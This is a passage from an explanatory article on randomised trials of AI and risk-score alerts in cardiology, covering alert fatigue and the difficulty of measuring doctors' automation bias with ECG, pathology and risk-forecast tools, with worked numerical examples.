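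REVEAL-HF tested this kind of estimate in people with heart failure, whose hearts cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs. The trial, reported in *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022), randomised 3,124 patients in the Yale New Haven hospitals. For 1,590 of them, doctors using the electronic record saw the patient's estimated risk of dying within a year and a risk category. For the other 1,534, doctors saw no estimate.

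The main outcome, death within a year or readmission within 30 days, occurred in 38.9% of the alert group and 39.3% of the usual-care group. The groups also did not differ significantly in the drugs doctors prescribed at discharge, or in how often doctors implanted defibrillators (devices that correct a dangerous heart rhythm) or referred patients to palliative care. The model's predictions were somewhat informative, with a C-statistic of 0.74.

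Tariq Ahmad, who led the trial, argued in Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022) that clinicians do not know what to do with such risk estimates. Part of the difficulty is that a high risk of death can be a reason to add drugs or implant a defibrillator, but for a very frail patient it may instead be a reason to discuss palliative care. The doctors had also just admitted these patients and given them intravenous diuretics, so they already knew the patients were seriously ill and may have learned little from the estimate.

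The trial could have missed a modest benefit. With about 1,500 patients in each group, the results are consistent with a true difference anywhere from about 4 percentage points in the alert's favour to 3 points against it. AJMC reports that the researchers thought the number might have helped a subset of patients too small for the trial to detect. The trial also randomised patients instead of doctors, so doctors could apply what they learned from the alerts to patients without one, which would make the two groups more alike. The unchanged treatment is still strong evidence against the alert, because the alert could help patients only by changing what doctors did.

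### Scores tied to a plan

The Canadian COACH trial paired each level of risk with a care plan. In *Trial of an Intervention to Improve Acute Heart Failure Outcomes*, Lee, Straus and colleagues (2023) studied people who came to ten Ontario hospitals with acute heart failure. Doctors used EHMRG30-ST to calculate each patient's risk of death. Low-risk patients went home within three days and received standardised care at an outpatient clinic, while high-risk patients stayed in hospital. All ten hospitals began with usual care and switched to the new approach on staggered, randomly assigned dates.

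Within 30 days, 12.1% of the 2,480 patients in the new phase had died or been admitted to hospital for a cardiovascular cause, compared with 14.5% of the 2,972 in the usual-care phase. After adjustment, the rate of these events was 12% lower in the new phase (confidence interval for the reduction, 1% to 22%), so the true benefit could be very small. By 20 months the figures were 54.4% and 56.2%. Early discharge appears to have been safe, since there were fewer than six deaths or hospital admissions among low-risk and intermediate-risk patients between discharge and their first clinic visit.

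The whole package helped patients, but the score may have contributed only part of the benefit. Prompt care at a heart clinic could help people with heart failure even if nobody calculated their risk. A hospital that adopts the score without the clinic would have nowhere to send the patients it identifies as safe to discharge. Dr Walsh, an outside commentator, said in The Hospitalist that it was unclear who would pay for such a programme in the United States.

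A plan also works only if somebody carries it out. In ALLEVIATE-HF, an implanted heart monitor issued an alert when a patient's risk of worsening heart failure was high, and the alert was supposed to lead to treatment. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ALLEVIATE-HF* (2026), only 31% of first high-risk alerts were followed by treatment within 14 days, and 36% of patients with an alert had still not received treatment after six months. The trial found no benefit. Cardiovascular deaths and heart failure events were more frequent in the alert group (hazard ratio 1.43), though the College describes this only as a numerical difference. Butler and colleagues, who ran the trial, suspect the approach was too conservative. Because so many alerts led to late treatment or none, the trial is weak evidence about what prompt treatment would have achieved.

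### Alerts from the electrocardiogram

The EAGLE trial gave primary care teams an AI-ECG result that they could check with an ultrasound scan. The model screened for signs of a low ejection fraction, which means that the heart pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. The alert concerned a present disease, not a future event. Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, randomised 120 teams with 358 clinicians, and half the teams had access to the AI results for their patients' routine electrocardiograms. In Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*, one of the researchers says that the teams could decide for themselves how to use the information.

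In a trial of 22,641 adults, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction within 90 days in 2.1% of the AI group and 1.6% of the usual-care group, or 5 more diagnoses per 1,000 people. Among patients with a positive AI result, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%. Mayo Clinic describes this as a 43% relative increase, but 43% is the increase in the odds; the share of these patients who were diagnosed rose by about a third. Only about half of the patients with a positive result in the AI group had an ultrasound scan, so many teams saw the result and did not follow it up, though they may have had a reason. The trial did not test whether the additional diagnoses helped patients live longer.

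*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 15,965 patients and 39 doctors at two hospitals in Taiwan. The model used the electrocardiogram to estimate a patient's risk of death. Doctors received an AI report for each patient in the intervention group, and a warning message if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in this group died, compared with 4.3% of the others. That is about 1 fewer death for every 143 patients, although the confidence interval for the relative reduction runs from 1% to 30%. The cardiologist Eric Topol noted in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had reducing deaths as its main outcome.

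Most of the benefit was in patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, whose death rate fell by 31%. HCPLive reports that these patients received more intensive care than similar patients in the control group, and that their cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. The drop in cardiac deaths is probably an overestimate, because it is based on very few deaths and the confidence interval runs from a 44% reduction to a 99% reduction. Lin and colleagues do not know exactly how the alert saved lives.

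The Taiwanese alert and REVEAL-HF both gave doctors a patient's risk of death without a plan like COACH's, yet deaths fell only in the Taiwanese trial. That trial was larger, but its information was probably also more useful. An electrocardiogram can reveal danger in a patient who seemed stable, whereas everyone in REVEAL-HF was already in hospital with heart failure, which is often fatal. A warning message also prompts the doctor to check the patient immediately, which a number alone does not. Naming a treatment may therefore matter less than giving the doctor new information in time to act on it.

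### What more treatment proves

Researchers have since run many more trials, but most didn't measure survival. In August 2026, Ong, Ang and colleagues published *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, a systematic review with a search updated that April. They found 31 randomised trials with about 1.7 million patients. AI significantly improved the main outcome in 22 of the trials, but that outcome was usually an intermediate step in care, such as making a diagnosis. About two-thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year, and only seven had a low risk of bias.

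Ong and colleagues could pool 11 of the trials. Software that supported decisions using medical images reduced major cardiovascular events by 26% (confidence interval 4% to 42%). For AI-ECG, the pooled result was a 22% rise in heart failure detection, but the interval ran from a 30% fall to a 114% rise. The trials' results varied so much that the average is of little use, and a hospital would learn more from the trial whose patients most resemble its own. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low for every outcome. EMJ's *AI Boosts Cardiovascular Care Outcomes* describes a more favourable review, which attributes both better outcomes and smoother workflow to AI. Ong and colleagues' caution seems better founded, because few of the trials they found lasted long enough to count deaths and heart attacks.

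The ALERT trial, presented in 2026, provides a good example of an intermediate result. Its software scanned heart ultrasound results for severe narrowing of the aortic valve or severe leakage of the mitral valve, and notified the care team. The trial included more than 700 American clinicians and over 2,000 ultrasounds. Cardiovascular Business' *AI-powered EHR alerts make a world of difference for cardiologists, heart patients* reports that researchers randomised patients to alerts or usual care. After 30 days, patients in the alert group were 27% more likely to have been reviewed by a team of specialists, and their odds of a valve procedure were 40% higher. If 10% of patients would have had a procedure without the alert, about 13.5% would have had one with it.

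There is good reason to think these additional procedures helped, because specialists can confirm severe valve disease on the scan and treatment can save lives. The researchers also report that patients of doctors who seldom refer people for valve procedures die more often, even after adjustment for risk. However, a 30-day count cannot distinguish patients who would never otherwise have had the procedure from those who had it sooner. Medtronic, which sells replacement valves, and Tempus, which makes the software, paid for the trial, so independent confirmation that patients live longer would be useful.

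When an alert is based on a forecast, an increase in treatment is weaker evidence that patients benefit. Suppose two alerts each lead doctors to prescribe a statin to 400 more people. One alert picks out people with a ten-year risk of 15%, and the other, badly calibrated, picks out people whose true risk is 3%. If the drug prevents a quarter of events, the first alert prevents 15 events and the second prevents 3. In a trial that counted only prescriptions, the two alerts would look equally successful. The CaRi-Heart pilot has the same limitation because it measured changes in prescribing.

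Well-targeted prescribing does not prove that patients benefit. In Kappen and colleagues' randomised trial, anaesthetists gave the additional drugs mainly to the right patients, and earlier trials had shown that the drugs worked, but sickness did not fall by a measurable amount.

Researchers often count prescriptions because measuring the effect on patients' health requires a very large, long trial. If an alert persuades doctors to treat an additional 20 in every 100 patients at 12% risk, and the drug prevents a quarter of events, the average risk in the group falls from 12% to 11.4%. A trial would need to follow roughly 45,000 patients in each group for ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Kappen and colleagues suggest first estimating the effect on patients with a decision model that combines the tool's accuracy with the known effects of treatment. That is a reasonable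 substitute if the tool is well calibrated for the patients in question, though Kappen and colleagues warn that effects on patients are not always predictable.

### An experiment with a marking scheme

Another way around the problem is to invent the patients, so that experts can decide the right answers in advance. Susanto (2025), in *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, did this with 102 doctors, 62% of whom were training in cardiology. Each doctor judged the ten-year risk of nine written cases and chose a treatment for each. The doctors had no help with three of the cases. For another three, they saw a percentage, a risk level and treatment advice from a standard American calculator. For the remaining three, they saw a risk level and treatment advice from a tool meant to represent AI, but were not told which tool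 it was.

| | No help | Standard calculator | "AI" tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct risk level | 44.1% | 45.8% | 70.9% |
| Correct statin choice | 35.3% | 60.5% | 64.4% |
| Correct aspirin choice | 67.3% | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Average time per case | 73 seconds | 63 seconds | 64 seconds |

A general practitioner, not a machine-learning model, wrote the "AI" advice. Three consultant cardiologists checked it, and the same four people settled the correct answers. A doctor who copied the tool's risk level without reading the case would therefore have scored close to 100%. Doctors never received bad "AI" advice, so the experiment measured how often they accept good advice and could not separate sound judgement from deference. The comparison with the standard calculator was also uneven, because some of the correct answers took account of factors the calculator ignores, such as obesity or a family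 history of early heart attack. A doctor could therefore lose marks by following the calculator.

The calculator hardly improved the doctors' judgement of risk, but it raised correct statin choices from 35.3% to 60.5%. This is probably because it also printed treatment advice, which the doctors could use whatever they thought of the risk level. The difference in aspirin choices could be due to chance. Directive advice influenced these doctors, but they did not accept it automatically. Even with correct "AI" advice in front of them, they misjudged the risk in 29% of cases, and some complained that the tool gave no reasons.

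*When impact trials are not feasible* also points out that clinicians may act differently with real patients than with written cases, and that invented patients have no outcomes to measure. In a clinic, doctors must also consider the patient's own views while other patients wait and other alerts appear on the screen.

### Alert fatigue

Doctors who see too many unhelpful alerts start to dismiss them without reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. This happens partly because most alerts can be false when few people have the disease, even if the software is fairly accurate. Suppose software checks the electrocardiograms of 1,000 people, 20 of whom (2%) have a weakly pumping heart. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have the disease, or 18 of the 20. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning that it does not flag 90% of the people without the disease. It wrongly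 flags the other 10%, which is 98 of the 980. The doctor gets 116 alerts, and about five out of six are false.

Designers can raise the risk threshold for alerts, which removes many false alerts but misses more patients. In a clinic where the disease is common, a much larger share of alerts will be correct.

| Per 1,000 people | True alerts | False alerts | Patients missed | Share of alerts that are true |
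|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% have the disease; sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 18 | 98 | 2 | 16% |
| 2% have the disease; sensitivity 70%, specificity 97% | 14 | 29 | 6 | 33% |
| 20% have the disease; sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 180 | 80 | 20 | 69% |

When 2% of people have the disease, the more sensitive setting misses 2 of the 20 patients and the stricter one misses 6, but this advantage depends on doctors reading the alerts. The more sensitive setting sends 116 alerts. If a doctor tired of false alerts dismisses half of them unread, and the true ones are spread evenly among them, she will find only 9 of the 20 patients. The stricter setting sends 43 alerts, and if she reads them all she will find 14. A hospital therefore needs to consider staff time when choosing the trigger level, and to record how many alerts staff open and follow up as well as how many the software sends.

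The workload from alerts depends on how many people the software monitors. In *Use of CIED Generated Heart Failure Risk Score (HFRS) Alerts*, Garner, Lunt and colleagues (2022) counted 367 high-risk alerts from 188 patients with implanted heart devices at a Liverpool hospital over two years. That is three or four a week, which a specialist team can probably manage. Software that screened 1,000 electrocardiograms a week at the more sensitive setting would produce more than 100 alerts.

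False alerts are harder to define for forecasts. If an alert flags patients whose average risk of dying within a year is 30%, and that estimate is accurate, 70 of every 100 will be alive a year later. None of those 70 alerts was a mistake, but a doctor who remembers the patients who survived may conclude that the alert is usually wrong and stop reading it.

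## Automation bias and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Doctors with this bias rely on software too much, for instance by signing off an electrocardiogram machine's printed diagnosis after barely glancing at the trace. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* includes a definition that describes the output as "a heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut. Doctors can also rely on software too little, as when they stop reading alerts.

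A doctor makes an error of commission by acting on wrong machine advice. For example, she might prescribe a drug to prevent blood clots because the machine printed "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, when the patient has a normal rhythm with some extra beats. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the printout may not mention a prolonged QT interval, a sign that the heart is slow to recover electrically after each beat. A doctor who doesn't measure the interval herself might then prescribe a drug that lengthens it further and sets off a dangerous rhythm. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine's output indicates that a case is normal, so errors of omission deserve at least as much attention as errors of commission.

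### Being right without looking

Most experiments measure automation bias by counting errors. If a doctor signs off a machine's correct reading without looking at the trace, these experiments would record a right answer and no bias. By the definition above, she still showed automation bias, because she let the machine's output replace her own look at the evidence and would have signed off a wrong reading just as readily.

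The glossary of *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) defines automation bias more narrowly, as unduly trusting automated output while ignoring contradictory information. Nothing in this trace contradicted the machine, so her behavior would not count as automation bias under that definition. The broader definition seems better here because it describes what she did and does not depend on whether the machine was right.

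The term "automation bias" should not cover everything that doctors accept without checking. Doctors act on a laboratory's potassium result without repeating the test, and this is not considered bias because they have good reason to trust the laboratory and could not improve on its result by looking at the blood. This is appropriate reliance, which means following a tool when it is likely to be right and departing from it when it is likely to be wrong. With an electrocardiogram, the doctor has the evidence in front of her and the training to read it. Accepting the machine's reading without checking is therefore appropriate only if she knows that the machine seldom errs on similar traces and that her own check would catch few of its mistakes.

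Agreeing with a machine's wrong diagnosis doesn't prove that a doctor has automation bias. She may have studied a difficult ECG trace carefully and would have made the same mistake alone. To detect the bias, researchers have to compare many decisions made with and without the machine's output.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A colleague's note of "AF?" could anchor a doctor as firmly as a machine's printout. An anchored doctor still examines the trace, but with an answer already in mind. Complacency is a lapse in monitoring. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* explains that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. Complacency makes automation bias more likely, but a fresh and unhurried doctor can also show the bias if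 she assumes the machine is more likely to be right than she is.

### Nine thousand readings in Brno

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 30 junior doctors at a Czech hospital, half of them training in cardiology. Each doctor read the same 100 printed electrocardiograms three times, four weeks apart, for a total of 9,000 readings. The researchers had removed the machine's diagnosis from the printouts, and three experienced cardiologists had agreed on the correct answers.

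In one round, the doctors had no help. In another, each trace came with a single diagnosis, and the researchers had deliberately made half of these diagnoses wrong. Half the doctors did these two rounds in the opposite order, so that practice would not favour either. In the last round, each trace came with four diagnoses, one of them right.

When the single diagnosis was right, the cardiology trainees accepted it 89.6% of the time and the other doctors 87.5%. When it was wrong, the trainees accepted it 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%, though chance could explain the gap between the groups.

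These acceptance rates overstate the harm, because some doctors would have made the same mistake alone. Comparing doctors' accuracy with and without an automated diagnosis is more informative. One regression appears to use readings with a wrong automated diagnosis as its baseline. Compared with those readings, the odds of a right answer were 1.4 times as high when doctors saw no diagnosis and 10.9 times as high when they saw a right one. A doctor who reads half the traces correctly when shown a wrong diagnosis would get about 58% right with no diagnosis and 92% with a right one.

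A 2018 analysis of the same 9,000 readings gives much larger figures. When the machine's diagnosis was wrong, accuracy dropped by 43% among the cardiology trainees and 59% among the others. Drops of that size do not fit odds of 1.4, so they were probably measured against accuracy when the machine was right, not against unaided reading. A drop measured that way includes the benefit of right advice as well as the harm of wrong advice.

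The doctors' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Cardiology trainees remained more confident than the others even when their answers could have endangered a patient.

Both groups did well when given a list of four diagnoses, and did better only when given a single correct one. Novotny and colleagues suggest that a list prevents anchoring. However, the list always included the right answer, and the doctors had already seen every trace twice, so the improvement may have had little to do with anchoring.

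The experiment differs from clinical work in some ways that would increase automation bias and others that would reduce it. The doctors knew nothing about the patients, whose symptoms might have exposed a wrong diagnosis, but they had unlimited time. Half of the single diagnoses were wrong, far more than a doctor would expect from a hospital machine, which probably made the participants more cautious.

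An older randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues compared doctors' readings with and without the machine's diagnosis. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) reports that in this trial the diagnosis raised doctors' accuracy from 53% to 68% when it was right and lowered it from 57% to 48% when it was wrong. The 15-point gain and 9-point loss would balance out if the machine were right about 38% of the time. A machine that was right more often than that would improve doctors' overall accuracy, even though they would still do worse on the traces it misread.

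### Wrong readings that reached patients

*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) uses hospital records to examine what happens when nobody corrects a machine's errors. The study collected 2,298 electrocardiograms that the machine had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The label was wrong on 442 of them (19%), from 382 patients.

For 92 of those 382 patients (24%), the doctor who ordered the test did not correct the mistake. Doctors started inappropriate treatment in 39 patients (10%), including drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots, and ordered unnecessary tests for 90 (24%). The wrong reading led to a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation in 43 patients (11%).

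Later papers sometimes give other figures. Lindow and colleagues, for example, write that the misdiagnosis changed the management of 42% of patients. That matches the 39 patients treated out of the 92 whose wrong reading went uncorrected. Those 39 are 10% of all patients with a wrong reading.

Lindow and colleagues' study covered 31 health centres in southern Sweden over six months of 2016. The machine had labelled 988 electrocardiograms as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm, and 89 of those labels were wrong. Doctors had recorded their own interpretation in 77 of the 89 cases, and in 36 of those 77 (47%) they had accepted the wrong label. Twelve patients started anti-clotting drugs they did not need, although none had a major bleed.

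The Swedish doctors, who were general practitioners, failed to correct about twice as large a share of errors as the doctors in Bogun and colleagues' study, probably because they had less practice at reading traces. In all nine cases where they asked a cardiologist, the patient got the right diagnosis. The traces contained enough information for a more skilled reader to correct the machine.

Smith reports a similar problem on his electrocardiogram blog, quoting his own 2019 study. When the conventional software was wrong about atrial fibrillation, the software and a doctor together were right only 62% of the time (confidence interval 52% to 71%).

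Records like these cannot show how many mistakes the machine caused, because some doctors might have mistaken extra beats for atrial fibrillation even without a printout. Studies that start from traces the machine labelled as atrial fibrillation also leave out every patient whose atrial fibrillation it missed, so they can measure errors of commission but not errors of omission.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct software alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, compared with having no software, while incorrect support increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more of the errors than people working without software. Because the control group had the same prescriptions, the additional misses are good evidence of errors of omission. People who expected a warning seem to have searched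 less carefully when none came.

### Accuracy gains and edit counts

A study can show that machine readings help doctors without showing whether automation bias is present. In *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (2023), Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues asked 892 people, from nurses and medical students to cardiology trainees, to read 30 electrocardiograms, then read the same 30 in a new order with the computer's report. Accuracy improved by 15.1%, and each reading took 52 seconds less. Every group improved, with medical students gaining the most (19.9%) and cardiology trainees the least (10.9%).

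Some of that gain may come from practice, since everyone read the traces without the report first. More importantly, the 15.1% combines traces that the computer read correctly with any that it misread. If most reports were right, a large overall gain could hide a serious loss on the few that were wrong. The time saving is also ambiguous, because a doctor who accepts the report without checking it would finish sooner too.

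How often doctors change the machine's report is another imperfect measure of automation bias. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) compared 159,630 automated reports from a Los Angeles hospital with the versions that doctors finalised. Doctors had changed the wording of 31.3%. They deleted "anterior infarct" (heart-attack damage to the front of the heart) from 44.6% of the reports that contained it. They most often added "prolonged QT interval", so they did catch some of the machine's omissions.

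The doctors in Chiu and colleagues' study left 68.7% of reports unchanged and edited the rest, so they did not approve everything. However, the researchers counted any difference in the text as a change and did not establish which version was right. A doctor could have corrected a mistake, introduced one or merely rephrased a sentence. Among the unchanged reports, some readings were presumably right and others were errors that the doctor missed.

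The share of reports that doctors changed fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. The hospital had adopted newer versions of the software, which probably made fewer mistakes, but doctors may also have become more inclined to accept its output. Counting edits does not separate these two effects. The differences by experience are equally hard to interpret. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%.

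The ambiguity also affects comparisons between products. Chiu and colleagues cite research in which AI-generated electrocardiogram reports needed fewer major edits than those from standard software. The AI reports may well have been better, but if doctors trust a product more, they will edit its reports less even when the reports are wrong.

### One doctor, several verdicts

Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time on her own and a tool is right 90% of the time. When she uses the tool, she is right in 92% of the cases where it is right and in 40% of the cases where it is wrong. The table shows the number of right answers in 1,000 cases, assuming that she is equally accurate on both kinds of case without the tool.

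| | Tool right (900 cases) | Tool wrong (100 cases) | All 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 630 | 70 | 700 (70%) |
| Doctor with the tool | 828 | 40 | 868 (86.8%) |
| Tool alone | 900 | 0 | 900 (90%) |

A researcher who looks only at overall accuracy will call the tool a success, since the doctor gets 168 more cases right with it. One who looks only at the cases the tool gets wrong will find strong automation bias, because the doctor's accuracy on them falls from 70% to 40%. A hospital manager who compares the doctor using the tool with the tool alone may conclude that her review does harm, since she gets 32 fewer cases right.

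Removing the automation bias would barely change the manager's comparison. If the clinician did as well on the cases the tool got wrong as she does without it, she would get 898 cases right, still 2 fewer than the tool. Most of the shortfall comes from the 72 cases where she rejected the tool's correct prediction.

The 30-point fall is correct only if she does equally well alone on both kinds of case, but traces that mislead software are often difficult for doctors too. If she would have got only 45 of those 100 cases right by herself, the tool lowered her accuracy on them by 5 points. She is still wrong in 60 of the 100 cases, but the tool caused far fewer of those errors.

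In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested software for diagnosing lung tissue. They asked eight pathologists to diagnose 658 cases both with and without the software's prediction, four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without the prediction and 91.7% with it.

The software showed a wrong prediction in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120, or 77.5%. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the software, so the 77.5% probably overstates automation bias. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the software.

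| What the researchers could report | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions that the final diagnosis matched | 93 of 120 | 77.5% |
| Wrong predictions that replaced a right diagnosis | 12 of 120 | 10% |
| All readings in which a wrong prediction replaced a right diagnosis | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| All readings that went from right to wrong for any reason | 32 of 5,264 | 0.6% |
| All readings that went from wrong to right | 477 of 5,264 | 9.1% |

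The 77.5% overstates the harm that the software did, but the 0.2% understates how easily it misled people, because the denominator includes thousands of readings in which the software was right and could not have misled anyone. A better measure of susceptibility would include only the readings in which the pathologist was right when working alone and the software was wrong. There were at most 39 of these: the 12 in which the diagnosis changed and the 27 in which the final diagnosis did not match the wrong prediction. Pathologists therefore abandoned a correct diagnosis at least 31% of the time when the software contradicted it.

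The software made few readings worse, mainly because it was right 97.7% of the time. If it were wrong in 10% of cases at another hospital, and wrong predictions led pathologists to switch from right to wrong as often as before, the share of readings harmed would rise from 0.2% to 1%. This estimate is uncertain because every pathologist saw every case, so the 120 wrong predictions probably come from only 15 cases.

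The software could also have done harm in the 81 readings that were wrong both times. The pathologist might have caught some of those mistakes with a second look or a colleague's opinion, but she has less reason to seek either when a prediction matches her reading. Average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 with the software.

### What changes with repeated use

A single-session experiment measures how doctors respond to a tool that is new to them, but their response may change with use. A doctor may check the tool's readings less after it has given a thousand correct ones. If it makes a few conspicuous mistakes, she may stop trusting it, or she may learn which traces it gets wrong and check those more carefully.

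*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes separate measures of how a tool affects its users' decisions. The immediate effect is the difference the tool makes the first time someone uses it. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it before, and the total effect is the sum of the two. The skilling effect is the difference between the decisions of a regular user who loses the tool and those of someone who never had it.

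The doctor in the earlier example is right 70% of the time without the tool. On her first day with it, she might be right in 92% of the cases where the tool is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, or 88.8% overall. If the 60% fell to 40% over six months, her overall accuracy would fall to the 86.8% given earlier. The immediate effect would then be a gain of 18.8 points and the habituation effect a loss of 2. A study of her first day would miss the loss, and a study that measured only the total effect after six months would show only a gain of 16.8 points. If she then worked without the tool and was right only 66% of the time, the skilling effect would be a loss of 4 points.

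To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomly assigning some doctors to have the tool throughout, others never to have it, and the rest to gain or lose it at different times. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 took any account of how users' behaviour changes. Randomising patients instead of doctors makes the effects harder to separate, because the same doctor then sees some patients with the tool and some without, and what she learns from the first group affects how she treats the second.

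In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Ten correct suggestions are still a short history, and the 30% error rate that followed gave readers more opportunity to become suspicious than a tool in routine use would.

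### Forecasts with no right answer on the day

Every measure so far requires someone to know the right answer in each case, and nobody does for a ten-year risk. Researchers therefore cannot detect automation bias by counting the mistakes of a doctor who uses a risk calculator, although she may still be subject to it.

There is good reason to expect automation bias to carry over to risk predictions. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* says the bias is more likely with heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system, all of which are present when a doctor uses a risk calculator in a ten-minute appointment. Mistakes in a forecast are also harder to notice. A doctor looking at a trace wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation may see the small waves that show a normal rhythm, but she has no similar clue that a risk estimate is miscalibrated.

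The clinician also gets almost no feedback. In the Swedish study, five of the twelve patients who wrongly started a drug to prevent clots later received a correct diagnosis, at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service. A man who starts a statin because of an inflated risk score may take it for decades, and if he never has a heart attack, his doctor may credit the drug.

Automation bias means replacing one's own judgement with an automated system's, but most doctors have little independent judgement of a ten-year risk to replace. In Susanto's experiment with written cases, doctors without help chose the correct risk level less than half the time. A doctor in that position who accepts the output of a well-calibrated equation is usually relying on it appropriately, even if she never questions it.

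A percentage also leaves the doctor to decide what to do, while a printed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation points almost directly to a treatment. Doctors in the REVEAL-HF trial saw their patients' risk of death and hardly changed what they did, which looks more like neglect than excessive trust. Many errors in a forecast make no practical difference. If a patient's risk is 20% and the tool gives 25%, both figures are well above the treatment threshold.

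*Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?* (2025), a cardiology editorial, treats the Framingham risk scores and automated electrocardiogram readings as the same kind of decision tool. This is reasonable when describing doctors' habits, because a doctor who rarely questions a printout probably rarely questions a score. But the 31% and 42% acceptance rates from Brno should not serve as estimates of how often doctors accept a miscalibrated risk, because they are for wrong diagnoses that a skilled reader could refute.

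The experiments apply best to errors in the inputs. If the record lists a former smoker as a current one, the calculated risk is already wrong when the doctor sees it, and the doctor can find out why. Researchers could put such errors in written cases and compare how many doctors notice them with and without the calculated score on the screen.

Direct evidence on forecasts is weaker. Susanto's experiment on ten-year risks included no wrong "AI" advice, and the British CaRi-Heart study included no deliberately wrong reports, so neither could show how often doctors follow a wrong forecast.

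Researchers could test for automation bias directly, even though no single forecast has a right answer. They could ask doctors to estimate risk from the records of past patients whose outcomes the researchers know, and give some of the doctors a tool that doubles every risk. Suppose that 6% of the patients went on to have a heart attack, doctors working alone estimated 7% on average, and the altered tool gave an average of 12%. If doctors who saw the tool's forecasts estimated 11% on average, their estimates would be four-fifths of the way from the unaided estimate to the tool's wrong figure. Researchers could measure this error across the group, but they couldn't tell which patients' estimates were wrong.

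### Signals that a doctor cannot see

AI-ECG models that use patterns no doctor can see are harder to check. Chiu and colleagues list several conditions that such models can infer, including high blood potassium, narrowed coronary arteries and a tendency to atrial fibrillation in someone whose rhythm is normal during the test. Asking a more skilled reader worked every time in the Swedish study, but it does not help with these models because a cardiologist cannot see the pattern either.

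One could argue that automation bias does not apply here. If the doctor could never have read the signal, the machine has not replaced her reading, and on Schwartz and colleagues' definition the trace contains no contradictory information for her to ignore. She is in much the same position as when she receives a potassium result from the laboratory.

A simple calculation partly supports this view. Suppose an AI-ECG model detects weak hearts with 90% accuracy. A doctor who always accepts its result will also be right 90% of the time. If she reverses one result in ten because the trace looks wrong to her, and her impression is unrelated to the hidden signal, she will be right only 82% of the time. Telling doctors to check the output by eye would therefore either make their decisions worse or lead them to sign off without really checking.

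But the doctor can still look beyond the trace by taking a history, examining the patient and ordering an ultrasound scan. An AI-ECG result can replace these steps, just as a printed diagnosis can replace a look at the trace. If a negative result leads the doctor to skip a scan she would otherwise have ordered for a breathless patient, she risks an error of omission. This is probably the more serious danger with hidden signals, because a positive result usually leads to another test, while a negative one may end the investigation.

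The trials of AI-ECG give only indirect evidence about automation bias. Teams in the EAGLE trial often did not order a scan after a positive result, so they did not follow the software automatically. But both EAGLE and the Taiwanese trial compared patients whose doctors had AI results with patients whose doctors did not. This design measures the net benefit of providing the results, but not how often doctors accepted a wrong one.

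When a model detects a disease the patient already has, researchers could measure automation bias directly by repeating the Brno experiment, using ultrasound to establish the correct diagnosis. They would give doctors the patient's history and a correct or incorrect AI-ECG result, then record whether the doctors ordered a scan. If the model instead predicts heart failure in five years, no scan can show at the time whether the prediction is correct, so researchers would have to compare groups of patients over time.

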